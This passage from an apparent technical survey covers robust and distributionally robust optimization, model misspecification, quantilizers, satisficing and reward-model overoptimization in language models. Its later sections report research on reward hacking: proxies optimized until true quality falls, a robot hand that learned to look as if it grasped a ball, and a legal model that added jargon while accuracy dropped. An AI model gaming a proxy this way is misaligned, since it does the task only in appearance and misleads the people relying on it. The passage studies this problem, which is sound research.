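Engineers have long built general safety margins into structures, for example by making the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski cite this practice in defence of cautious methods and point out that a planner can get a similar margin by enlarging U. But a solver with a larger U adds material only where the listed errors require it, while thicker bars also help against many loads that nobody listed.

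## Distributionally robust optimization against a family of probability distributions

Robust optimization treats every error in the uncertainty set alike, which wastes information when the analyst has years of records. Stochastic programming, which Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale introduced independently in 1955, instead treats the uncertain quantities Z as random, assumes their probability distribution P is known, and minimizes the average loss. But nobody knows P exactly, and a solver can exploit errors in P just as it exploits errors in single numbers.

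Distributionally robust optimization lies between the two. Let ℓ(x, Z) be the loss from decision x when the uncertain quantities turn out to be Z. The analyst chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions that P might be, and the problem is to

- choose x to minimize the largest value of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] over all P in 𝒫.

The problem is like a game in which the planner picks x and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst distribution in 𝒫. It reduces to stochastic programming if 𝒫 contains only one distribution, and to robust optimization if 𝒫 contains every distribution on an uncertainty set U, because the opponent then puts all the probability on the worst point of U.

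### Moments, divergences and distances

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes three main kinds of ambiguity set. A moment set contains all distributions with given averages, such as a particular mean and variance. It requires little data but includes some odd distributions. If only the mean and variance are known, the chance of a value at least three standard deviations from the mean can be as high as 11%, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution.

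A divergence set contains every distribution within a radius r of a reference distribution, usually the sample itself with probability 1/N on each of N observations. The difference can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Pearson divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the probabilities. With either, the opponent can only reweight the recorded observations. For a school district with records of 100 mornings, the opponent could make the snowy ones more probable but couldn't add a worse snowstorm than any on record.

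The distributions in a Wasserstein set can include values that don't appear in the recorded data. If two distributions are piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work of moving a grain is its weight times the distance it moves. With a radius of one minute, the opponent could add one minute to every recorded delay, or 100 minutes to the delay on one morning in 100.

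### Scarf's newsvendor

Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much to stock before knowing the demand. Suppose a football club prints match programmes at a cost of c each and sells them for p each, and unsold copies are worthless. Demand D has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the club knows nothing else about it. If the club prints q copies, it sells D − max(D − q, 0), so its expected profit is

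pμ − cq − p·E[max(D − q, 0)].

For any number y, max(y, 0) is half of |y| + y, and the average of |y| is at most the square root of the average of y². Setting y = D − q gives

E[max(D − q, 0)] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ)).

The two sides are equal when D is always the same distance from q, so the worst distribution has just two values, one on each side of q. Substituting this bound into the profit and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives Scarf's order:

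q = μ + (σ/2)(√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))).

Suppose a club prints match programmes for $1 each and sells them for $10, and demand has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300. Scarf's rule gives an order of 1,000 + 150 × (3 − 1/3) = 1,400. Under the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, demand is 900 with probability 0.9 and 1,900 with probability 0.1, and the expected profit from this order is $8,100. If the club assumed normal demand, it would print 1,384, enough to cover demand 90% of the time, and expect a profit of $8,474.

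In this case robustness hardly changes the decision, and if demand really is normal, Scarf's order costs the club only about 70 cents a match. It has more effect on the forecast, and the orders themselves differ more when programmes are very cheap or very expensive to print:

| Cost per programme | Order assuming normal demand | Scarf's order | Expected profit assuming normal demand | Guaranteed expected profit |
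|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1,616 | 2,029 | $9,655 | $9,380 |
| $1 | 1,384 | 1,400 | $8,474 | $8,100 |
| $5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $3,803 | $3,500 |
| $9 | 616 | 600 | $474 | $100 |
| $9.50 | 507 | 0 | $191 | $0 |

The robust order can be larger than the normal one. When programmes cost 20 cents, it is a quarter larger, because running out loses the club more money than printing too many. In the last row the formula gives an order of 381, but its worst case includes negative demand. If the club rules that out, the worst case is zero demand at about 8% of matches. Each programme then brings in at most $9.17 on average, less than it costs, so the club prints none.

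The main weakness of moment sets is that they include distributions few clubs have, such as one where demand is always exactly 900 or 1,900. Anyone with ample records could rule out such a distribution, so researchers turned to sets centred on the sample.

### Robustness as a penalty

A divergence set has almost the same effect as adding a penalty to the objective. Suppose that a decision would have led to losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N on the N days in the sample, with mean m and standard deviation s. The opponent changes the probability of day i from 1/N to (1 + hᵢ)/N. The hᵢ must average zero, and a Pearson set of radius r requires the average of hᵢ² to be at most r. The expected loss then rises by the average of hᵢ(ℓᵢ − m), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √r × s. The opponent can reach this limit by making each hᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ − m, as long as no probability becomes negative.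 The worst-case expected loss is then

m + √r × s.

Kuhn and colleagues show that most other smooth divergences give the same formula, up to a constant factor on r, when r is small and losses are bounded.

Suppose a risky plan costs 100 on average with a standard deviation of 50, and a steady plan costs 104 with a standard deviation of 10. A solver that minimizes the average picks the risky plan. With r = 0.04, the penalties are 10 and 2, so the worst-case costs are 110 and 106, and the solver picks the steady plan because the risky plan's slightly lower average no longer makes up for its much greater variation. When the loss is convex in x, the worst-case expectation is also convex, whereas directly minimizing a mean plus a variance penalty can be computationally hard.

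A Wasserstein set penalizes sensitivity to Z. If changing Z by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then moving probability an average distance of r changes the expected loss by at most rL. For a portfolio, L is the square root of the sum of the squared holdings. The earlier portfolio, which resulted from a one-point error, held 635% of one asset and −535% of another. On the investor's figures, its expected return is 14.4%, compared with 8.5% for an even split between the two assets. With a radius of one percentage point, the worst-case expected returns are 6.0% and 7.8%, so the even split is better. As the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio becomes equal weights, the rule that DeMiguel and colleagues found hard to beat.

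The penalty changes the decision only if some decisions are more sensitive than others. In the programme example, one unit of demand changes the profit by at most $10, however many copies the club prints. A Wasserstein set with a small radius r therefore lowers the worst-case profit by $10 × r for every reasonable order. The club's profit forecast becomes more cautious, but it prints the same number of copies as it would have without the penalty.

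The radius in these methods limits how far the data may differ from the sample, whereas the divergence penalties in AI training limit how much the system's own behaviour changes.

### Choosing the radius

If 𝒫 contains the true distribution, every decision's true expected loss is at most its worst-case expected loss over 𝒫. This holds for all decisions at once, including the one the solver selects, so the optimizer's curse can't make the solver's reported value too optimistic. An analyst can choose a radius for which 𝒫 contains the true distribution in at least 95% of random samples. The reported value is then an upper bound on the selected decision's true expected loss with at least that probability. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye showed in 2010 how to obtain such a guarantee for sets based on an estimated mean and covariance matrix.

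For Wasserstein sets, this approach can require a very large radius. With d uncertain quantities, where d is more than 2, the typical distance between a sample of N observations and the true distribution can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d). With ten quantities, halving the radius may then take about a thousand times as much data.

A much smaller set is often enough, because the analyst only needs a limit on the expected loss, not on every feature of the distribution. For one plan fixed in advance, the usual 95% upper confidence limit in a large sample is m + 1.645 × s/√N. A Pearson set gives the same limit if r = 1.645²/N. With 100 observations and a standard deviation of $2,000, r is 0.027 and the margin above m is $329. The limit is valid even though the set can't contain the true distribution if values outside the sample are possible. When the solver picks the plan from many candidates, the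 radius has to be larger, and the increase depends on how varied the candidates are.

Kuhn and colleagues report similar results for likelihood sets, which use the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its two distributions swapped. For a fixed confidence level and a large sample of size N, a radius that shrinks like 1/N gives the tightest possible bound. If the radius stays constant at r, the chance that the bound fails falls roughly like e^(−rN).

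Analysts often solve the problem with several radii on part of the data and keep the radius that performs best on the rest. This avoids excessive caution, but the chosen radius's score is again the best of several noisy estimates, so they need fresh data for an unbiased estimate of its performance.

All these guarantees assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the sample, and the simplest versions also assume independent observations. They limit the average loss, not the loss on any particular day, so a club that prints 1,400 programmes can still sell only 300 at a rainy match.

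### When the model of the data is wrong

Many analysts fit a standard distribution to their data instead of using the raw sample. The fitted distribution can be wrong in a way that more data will not correct. Three common methods deal with this differently:

- Estimate, then optimize: fit the model by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible, and find the best decision for the fitted model.
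- Integrated estimation: choose the model parameters whose resulting decision would have cost least on the sample.
- Sample optimization: minimize the average cost on the sample, without a model.

Suppose the club has records of 100 matches, demand really is normally distributed, and programmes cost $1. If the club estimates the distribution first, it uses all the data to locate the 90th percentile, and its order is typically off by about 40 copies. Sample optimization takes the 90th percentile of the records, which depends mostly on the few best-attended matches, and its order is typically off by about 51 copies.

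Suppose demand is really exponential with a mean of 1,000, but the club still fits a normal distribution. With plenty of data, the fitted mean and standard deviation are both close to 1,000. If programmes cost $5, the club prints 1,000 instead of the best number, 693, and earns $213 less per match on average than it would with the best order, however much data it collects. If they cost $1, it prints 2,282 instead of 2,303 and earns only 22 cents less. The harm from the same wrong model therefore depends on the decision. Sample optimization would eventually find the best order in both cases.

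For a single product, integrated estimation is the same as sample optimization here, because any order the club might want is optimal under some normal distribution. The two differ when a few parameters determine many decisions.

In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) compare integrated estimation with estimating first. They measure regret, the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision, and split it into parts by how fast each shrinks as the sample size n grows. When the model is wrong, part of the regret never shrinks, and this part is never larger for integrated estimation than for estimating first. The next part, which shrinks like 1/√n, is zero for integrated estimation but generally not for estimating first. Estimating first can have an advantage only in the part that shrinks like 1/n,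 which determines which method has lower regret when the model is right or very nearly right.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, add sample optimization to the comparison. They let the model's error shrink like n^(−α) as the sample grows, while sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. This is a mathematical device for comparing the two errors at similar sizes, since real models don't improve by themselves when somebody collects more data. The ranking depends on α:

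| Model error compared with sampling error | Estimate, then optimize | Integrated estimation | Sample optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller (α above ½) | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
| Similar (α = ½) | Most bias, least variance | Middle on both | No bias, most variance |
| Much larger (α below ½) | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

In the middle row, any of the three methods can perform best. Lan and colleagues simulated a newsvendor with several products whose average demands all depended on one unknown parameter. They distorted the true distribution in two ways. When the two errors were of similar size, integrated estimation had the lowest regret under both distortions. In the other two regimes, the simulations matched the table.

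A real model's error usually stays the same as data accumulate, so the analyst moves down the table as the sample grows. If the model's error is about 0.1 on the scale where sampling error is 1/√n, the two are equal at around 100 observations. A simple model is better with far fewer observations than that, and the raw sample is better with far more. But nobody knows the size of the model's error beforehand. Sample optimization is also harder to use when the decision must depend on features such as the weather or the opposing team, because most combinations of features will have few or no past cases.

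Some model errors do almost no harm because a change in the model's parameters can approximate them. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, while the true density is proportional to (1 + tz)e^(−z²/2) wherever that is positive. No normal distribution has this shape, but for small t, 1 + tz is nearly e^(tz), and multiplying the normal density by e^(tz) moves its mean to t. Maximum likelihood estimates that mean, and the remaining error is of order t². This holds for any cost function. Other errors are harmless only for particular decisions, as with the $1 programmes.

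Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of decisions. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, give an example with three options whose true costs are 1, 2 and 2. The model can predict only (10, 1.1, 1) or (1, 3, 100). Least squares selects the first prediction because it is much closer to the truth, and the solver then picks the third option, at a cost of 2. The second prediction is far off for the third option but leads to the best choice. Bennouna and colleagues say that SPO+, a well-known integrated method, also fails here, but the formula they print gives a loss of 20 for the first prediction and 1 for the second, so SPO+ would select the second. They propose measuring a model's error by the extra cost of the best decision it can lead to, which is zero in this example. This is close to fidelity as defined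 earlier, because predicted costs only have to rank the best option first.

The 2025 results assume smooth problems whose best decision lies away from any constraint, so they don't cover linear programs, whose optima lie at corners. Lan and colleagues leave constrained problems to future work. Neither paper includes a distributionally robust method in its comparison.

### What no ambiguity set covers

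An ambiguity set contains distributions of Z. The modeler fixes the loss function ℓ and the quantities in Z before the opponent chooses a distribution, so enlarging the set can't add to either.

In the earlier example of an omitted goal, a and b share ten units of a resource and the formal objective is a alone. Suppose the analyst is unsure what a unit of a is worth and allows any average value from 0.8 to 1.2. The worst-case objective is 0.8a, which is still highest at a = 10, with nothing left for b. If large amounts of a were also very unpredictable, a variance penalty might stop the search earlier, but the stopping point would depend on how unpredictable a is, not on how much people need b.

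A set of distributions can cover an unlisted variable by accident if the variable's effect looks like a change in a listed one. If the printer sometimes delivers after the match, the club then loses the same amount as it would with zero demand, and a wide enough set includes that case. But if the club must also pay to dispose of unsold programmes, it can lose more than the printing cost, which is the model's largest possible loss under any distribution of demand.

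The standard problem also assumes that 𝒫 is the same for every decision. Suppose the airline whose forecasts spiralled down to 30 full-fare sales allows for anything from 25 to 80. The range includes the 80 sales it could have had, but low demand is the worst case when reserving seats, so the airline reserves only 25 and its revenue stays at $24,000 instead of the possible $34,000.

The airline would do better with an ambiguity set that depends on the decision. Suppose it knows that 50 customers prefer the discount fare, and that at least 70% of those who can't get it will pay the full fare. If it protects 90 seats, all 50 miss the discount and at least 35 of them pay in full. Those 35, the 30 customers who buy only full-fare tickets, and the 10 who buy only discount tickets guarantee $28,000 in revenue, the highest guarantee of any protection level. But to write down this set, the airline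 has to know that the flexible customers exist, and it can't tell them apart from other customers in its sales records.

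## How much optimization a given model error can bear

Robust methods change the formal problem and require the analyst to specify which errors to allow for. An analyst who can't do that could instead keep the original problem and search less hard for its optimum. Whether this helps depends on how the error is distributed across the solutions.

### An error that is small everywhere

As noted earlier, if f and V differ by at most ε at every feasible solution, the exact optimum of f loses at most 2ε of true value. To see why, let x_f be the solution with the highest f and x* the one with the highest V. Then

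V(x_f) ≥ f(x_f) − ε ≥ f(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε.

The outer inequalities follow from the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no solution has a higher f than x_f. The bound holds however strong the solver is. The loss can reach 2ε: if two options are truly worth 9 and 11 and the model values both at 10, then ε is 1 and the solver may pick the option worth 9, a loss of 2. A solver that stops up to δ short of the highest f can lose up to 2ε + δ, so a weaker search only makes the guarantee worse.

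The condition is hard to meet because ε is an error in the value of a solution, and a small error in an input can make ε enormous. In Doyle's example, an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes can make the system unstable and its long-run cost infinite. The condition must also hold at every solution the solver might return, and testing typical solutions cannot establish that.

### An error that is small on average

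Suppose a school district can choose among a million bus timetables. The formal objective scores all but ten of them correctly, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other ten would strand children and are each worth −100, but the objective doesn't include stranded children and scores each of these timetables at 2. The average error over all the timetables is only about 0.001.

If the planners draw N timetables at random and keep the one with the highest score, they get these results:

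| Timetables compared | Chance of including a flawed one | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | −8.6 |
| All | 100% | −100 |

The objective is the same in every row. A stronger search does worse because it is more likely to reach one of the ten timetables where the objective is badly wrong.

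The average error still gives some protection against a weak search. The search can pick a timetable only if it is among the N random draws, so it picks any given timetable at most N times as often as a single draw would. The average error at the chosen timetable is therefore at most N times the average error over all timetables. This limit is about 0.03 for 30 draws and about 1 for 1,000, which is as large as the whole range of sound timetables.

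### Shorter planning horizons

A planner that acts over time can limit its search by looking fewer steps ahead. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for such planning, each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state with certain probabilities. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate reward, which gives an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps.

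Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study a planner that knows the rewards but has to estimate the probabilities from n observations of each action in each state. The true goal has horizon H*, and the planner may use a shorter horizon H. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner loses at most

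R(H* − H) + 2RH² √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n)).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and Π the number of policies (complete rules for choosing actions) that could be optimal at horizon H for some set of probabilities. The term R(H* − H) limits the loss from ignoring distant rewards. The other term limits the loss from errors in the model, and its proof applies the 2ε bound to policies. That term shrinks with more data but grows at least as fast as H².

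Π also grows with the horizon. A planner that uses only the immediate reward has one possible policy, ties aside. With a long enough horizon, a problem with 10 states and 2 actions has at least 256 potentially optimal policies out of 1,024. The planner then has many more chances to pick one that merely fits the errors in its data.

If we treat the logarithm as constant, the bound is lowest when H is proportional to √n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data. For the problem with 10 states, a horizon of 10 steps would require about 11,000 observations of every action in every state, allowing for all 1,024 policies and a 5% chance of failure.

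In practice the planner needs far less data than that. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, with a true discount factor of γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 runs of 10 steps and planned with various discount factors. The loss was typically lowest at an intermediate discount factor, which rose with the amount of data. On average the best factor was between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps. These problems probably favour short horizons, because each action leads at random to one of five states and the effects of a choice soon fade.

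A short horizon loses reward when the model is right and giving up some reward now would bring more later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, a planner refuses to give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 10 five steps later, because the later reward is discounted to 10 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.78.

To set the horizon, the planner needs to know how inaccurate the model is, and cross-validation can estimate this from the data. Jiang and colleagues chose policies with a model estimated from two thirds of the data and scored them on a model estimated from the rest. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every sample size. But it detects only errors due to too little data, and would miss a cost that every record omits, because both models would omit it.

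*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Its planner learns a model from experience and replans after every real observation. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Extending the horizon from the standard 6 steps to 20 raised the return on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and lowered it on the other three by 8.8% to 85.8%. Some of that drop may have come from a poorer search, since the planner sampled the same number of plans at each horizon and there are more possible plans at longer horizons.

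### Sampling from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which limits the search by how unusual an action is. It starts with a distribution D of ordinary actions, such as those people would take in the same situation. It ranks them by f and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under D. With q = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero it approaches choosing the action that scores highest on f among those D allows.

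The quantilizer never picks an action with more than 1/q times its probability under D. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the average under the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the average under D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as ordinary behaviour, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This limit applies even to harms that nobody has thought of. If one person in ten million would eat 200 bouillon cubes for dinner, a 0.01-quantilizer for menus would serve them at most once in 100,000 dinners.

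In the timetable example, if all million timetables are equally ordinary, the best q is about 4.5%. This gives an average true value of 0.955, compared with 0.94 at q = 10%, 0.89 at 1% and −0.01 at 0.1%. To find this q, the planners must know the average hidden loss of an ordinary timetable, which is about 0.001. If they thought it was a hundred times smaller, they would choose a q of about 0.45%, and the average true value would be only 0.77.

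When f is right, the quantilizer loses the difference between the value of the best action and the average value of the top fraction, which is about 0.02 here. The loss is much larger when the best solution is rare. If one ordinary proposal in a million would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it only once in 10,000 tries.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Over ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D. If the harm from each decision adds up, the total is still at most 10 times the total under D. That limit may not hold when the harm depends on the actions in combination, as when a single sale of shares does no harm but a thousand in a row crash the market.

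The guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes V = f + h, where h is everything the formal objective leaves out, and assumes that h averages at least −k over ordinary actions. Which strategy has the best guaranteed value then depends on the limits on h:

- If h has an upper limit but no lower one, quantilizing has the best guarantee, although the best q may be 1.
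- If h is never below −c but has no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing f, which loses at most c, or imitating D.
- If h has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

A lower limit on h works like the condition for the 2ε bound, so maximizing f is safe if c is small. An upper limit matters because ordinary behaviour might be acceptable only because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms. If half of ordinary actions have a large hidden benefit and half an equally large hidden harm, h averages zero, but the top fraction of actions ranked by f may all be harmful.

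Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks in which the programs received a flawed objective. In one, they had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the objective measured only how far it leaned. Programs that maximized the flawed objective did badly by the true one in all three tasks, and quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better. However, quantilizing clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task with an upper limit on h. One likely reason is that there were too few examples, since the top 1% of 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games.

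The online post *when to use quantilization* lists three conditions a real task would have to meet for quantilization to suit it. A result somewhat better than a human's must be good enough, people must express everything important in either the objective or their demonstrations, and the system must not make large unnoticed benefits less frequent. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

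### Stopping at a target

Satisficing means accepting a solution that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people often decide this way when a problem is complex. The rule is incomplete as an instruction to a solver because it doesn't specify which solution to pick when several reach the target. For example, a plan with 200 bouillon cubes reaches any moderate target for dry weight. MIRI mentions an AI system that meets its target by building another system that maximizes.

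*Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) adds a way to choose. The planner sets a target τ for the expected reward, and the solver looks for the solution that depends least on the data being right. Let P̂ be the distribution in the data and Δ(P, P̂) the distance from it to another distribution P, such as the Wasserstein distance. The problem is to

- minimize κ
- subject to τ − E_P[reward] ≤ κ × Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

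The expected reward can fall below the target by at most κ times the distance between the data and the truth, where κ is called the fragility.

The portfolio example with two nearly identical assets shows how the target affects fragility. The investor estimates the expected returns at 9% and 8%, but the true figure is 8% for both. The solver finds the least sensitive portfolio that reaches the target under these estimates. As in the Wasserstein penalty, κ is the square root of the sum of the squared holdings.

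| Target return | Holding of the first asset | Holding of the second asset | Fragility κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 50% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 9% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 200% | −100% | 2.24 |
| 14.35% | 635% | −535% | 8.30 |

All four portfolios have a true expected return of 8%, so raising the target only widens the gap between the target and the true expected return and increases the damage that other errors can do.

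The planner has to choose a target instead of a radius for an ambiguity set. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, suggest

τ = Z − χs/√N,

where Z is the best average reward on N records, s is the standard deviation of the reward from that best solution, and χ reflects how cautious the planner is. If the best average profit is $10,000 a day with a standard deviation of $2,000 over 100 days, then χ = 2 gives a target of $9,600. If the data are exactly right, the planner loses at most the $400 between the two figures, and knows this beforehand. Sim and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable target, the solution is the same as that of distributionally robust optimization with a particular radius. The two methods can therefore lead to the same decision, but managers may find it easier to state an acceptable loss of profit than a Wasserstein distance.

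Marks (2013) describes a "satisficer's curse", in which an option chosen because its estimate passes a positive threshold is overvalued on average. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a company accepts the first project with an estimate above 2. The accepted project has an average estimate of 2.6 but an average true value of 1.3, well below the threshold. With errors like these, picking the highest of 1,000 estimates instead would raise both the average disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) and the average true value from 1.3 to 2.3.

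### Limits on how far a language model may move

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers. They then either pick the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual measure of optimization strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting distribution of answers from the original model's.

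For best-of-n, the limit on divergence given earlier follows from the ranking. Let u be an answer's percentile by predicted reward, from 0 to 1. Originally u is uniform, and the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this new density. Since ln u then averages −1/n, the result is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if there are no ties and an upper bound otherwise.

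Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true goal as the divergence grows. Human judgments were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimized answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

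- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when n = 147. It is 0.83 at n = 10, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, so sampling several times more answers than the optimum lowers the score only slightly.

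Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the curves. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the language model itself larger barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. Small, well-aimed changes can also greatly alter behaviour, and when errors are heavy-tailed, a search can raise the proxy without limit with almost no divergence.

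During training, developers often subtract from the reward λ times the divergence. The distribution that maximizes this combined objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(f/λ). If one answer scores 5 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows about 150 times when λ = 1 and about 22,000 times when λ = 0.5. A quantilizer never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 1/q, but this method has no such fixed limit. In the timetable example, even the best λ, about 0.37, gives an average true value of only 0.66, compared with 0.94 for best-of-30 and 0.955 for the quantilizer. The penalty method depends on the size of the scores, and the flawed timetables score twice as high as the best sound one, whereas the other two methods use only the ranking.

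In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score at any divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Where the peak lies and what moves it

A proxy can be wrong without making true reward rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, but the underlying theory also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

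That theory comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which proves under stated conditions that the expected true reward has at most one peak. For best-of-n, let g(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy. The average true reward of the selected answer is the integral of g(u)nuⁿ⁻¹, and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

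Cov(g(u), ln u) = 0,

with the covariance taken over the answers that best-of-n selects. At the peak, in other words, a higher percentile by the proxy no longer goes with a higher true reward among those answers. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves conditions of this kind to find the best setting, but it needs a sample of true rewards to do so.

One batch of answers can provide the whole curve. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) draws 256 answers to each prompt and sorts them by the proxy. If someone picks n of the N answers at random and keeps the best, the answer of rank i (counting from the lowest) is the one kept with probability

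C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives the expected result for every n up to 256. But estimates for large n depend on a few top answers, and a flaw that affects one answer in 100,000 will usually be missing from the batch.

The peak can come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Over the whole run, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. Training software often reports divergence per token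 (a word or part of one), whereas Gao and colleagues count it over a whole answer. If the 0.007 is per token, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2, which is less surprising. Either way, a divergence limit copied from another project could have been far too loose.

The safe amount of divergence should depend on how much the developers know about people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier work for taking the reward model as given, and treats divergence and the amount of preference data as separate budgets. Likewise, in the planning-horizon bound, more data allows a longer search.

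*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, under a divergence penalty with weight λ, the loss from using a proxy instead of the true reward depends on 1/λ and the proxy's mean squared error. A developer who knew that error could in principle use it to choose λ. The result assumes that the proxy is right on average over repeated trainings, so it doesn't cover a reward model that always scores longer answers higher. According to the paper, the gap between the two rewards can also grow without limit even if the reward model fits people's comparisons perfectly.

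Changing the score can work better than limiting the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model and subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from the answer's score before choosing the best of N answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew with ordinary best-of-N, but kept rising with the penalty. The developer doesn't need to know the N at which accuracy would peak, but the method depends on unfamiliarity indicating error. The penalty can't catch a familiar kind of mistake, and it may reject a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

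Retraining the reward model on new human judgments during optimization also helps, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and it must fail if the rounds are too short.

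*Rent-Seeking Language Models* instead checks a share of the training answers against the gold reward and penalizes the model for proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. Frequent checks reduced the unsupported reward. The gold model defines the true goal in these experiments, so a check is always right, but human checkers can be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The same viewers would have approved it again if they had checked more often.

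## Writing and repairing formal problems with language models

Language models can also write the formal problem. A user describes a decision in words, and the model turns the description into variables, an objective and constraints, then writes a program that passes them to a solver. This lets people without training in operations research get an optimized plan, but they may not be able to tell whether the program solves the right problem.

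Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, illustrate the task with a group of power plants. The user wants to meet each hour's demand at the lowest cost, and the plants that are running must have enough spare capacity in case demand is higher than predicted. For a given hour, let xᵢ be the output of plant i, Pᵢ its maximum output and R the required reserve. Let uᵢ be 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. The survey's example model requires

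Σ (Pᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ R.

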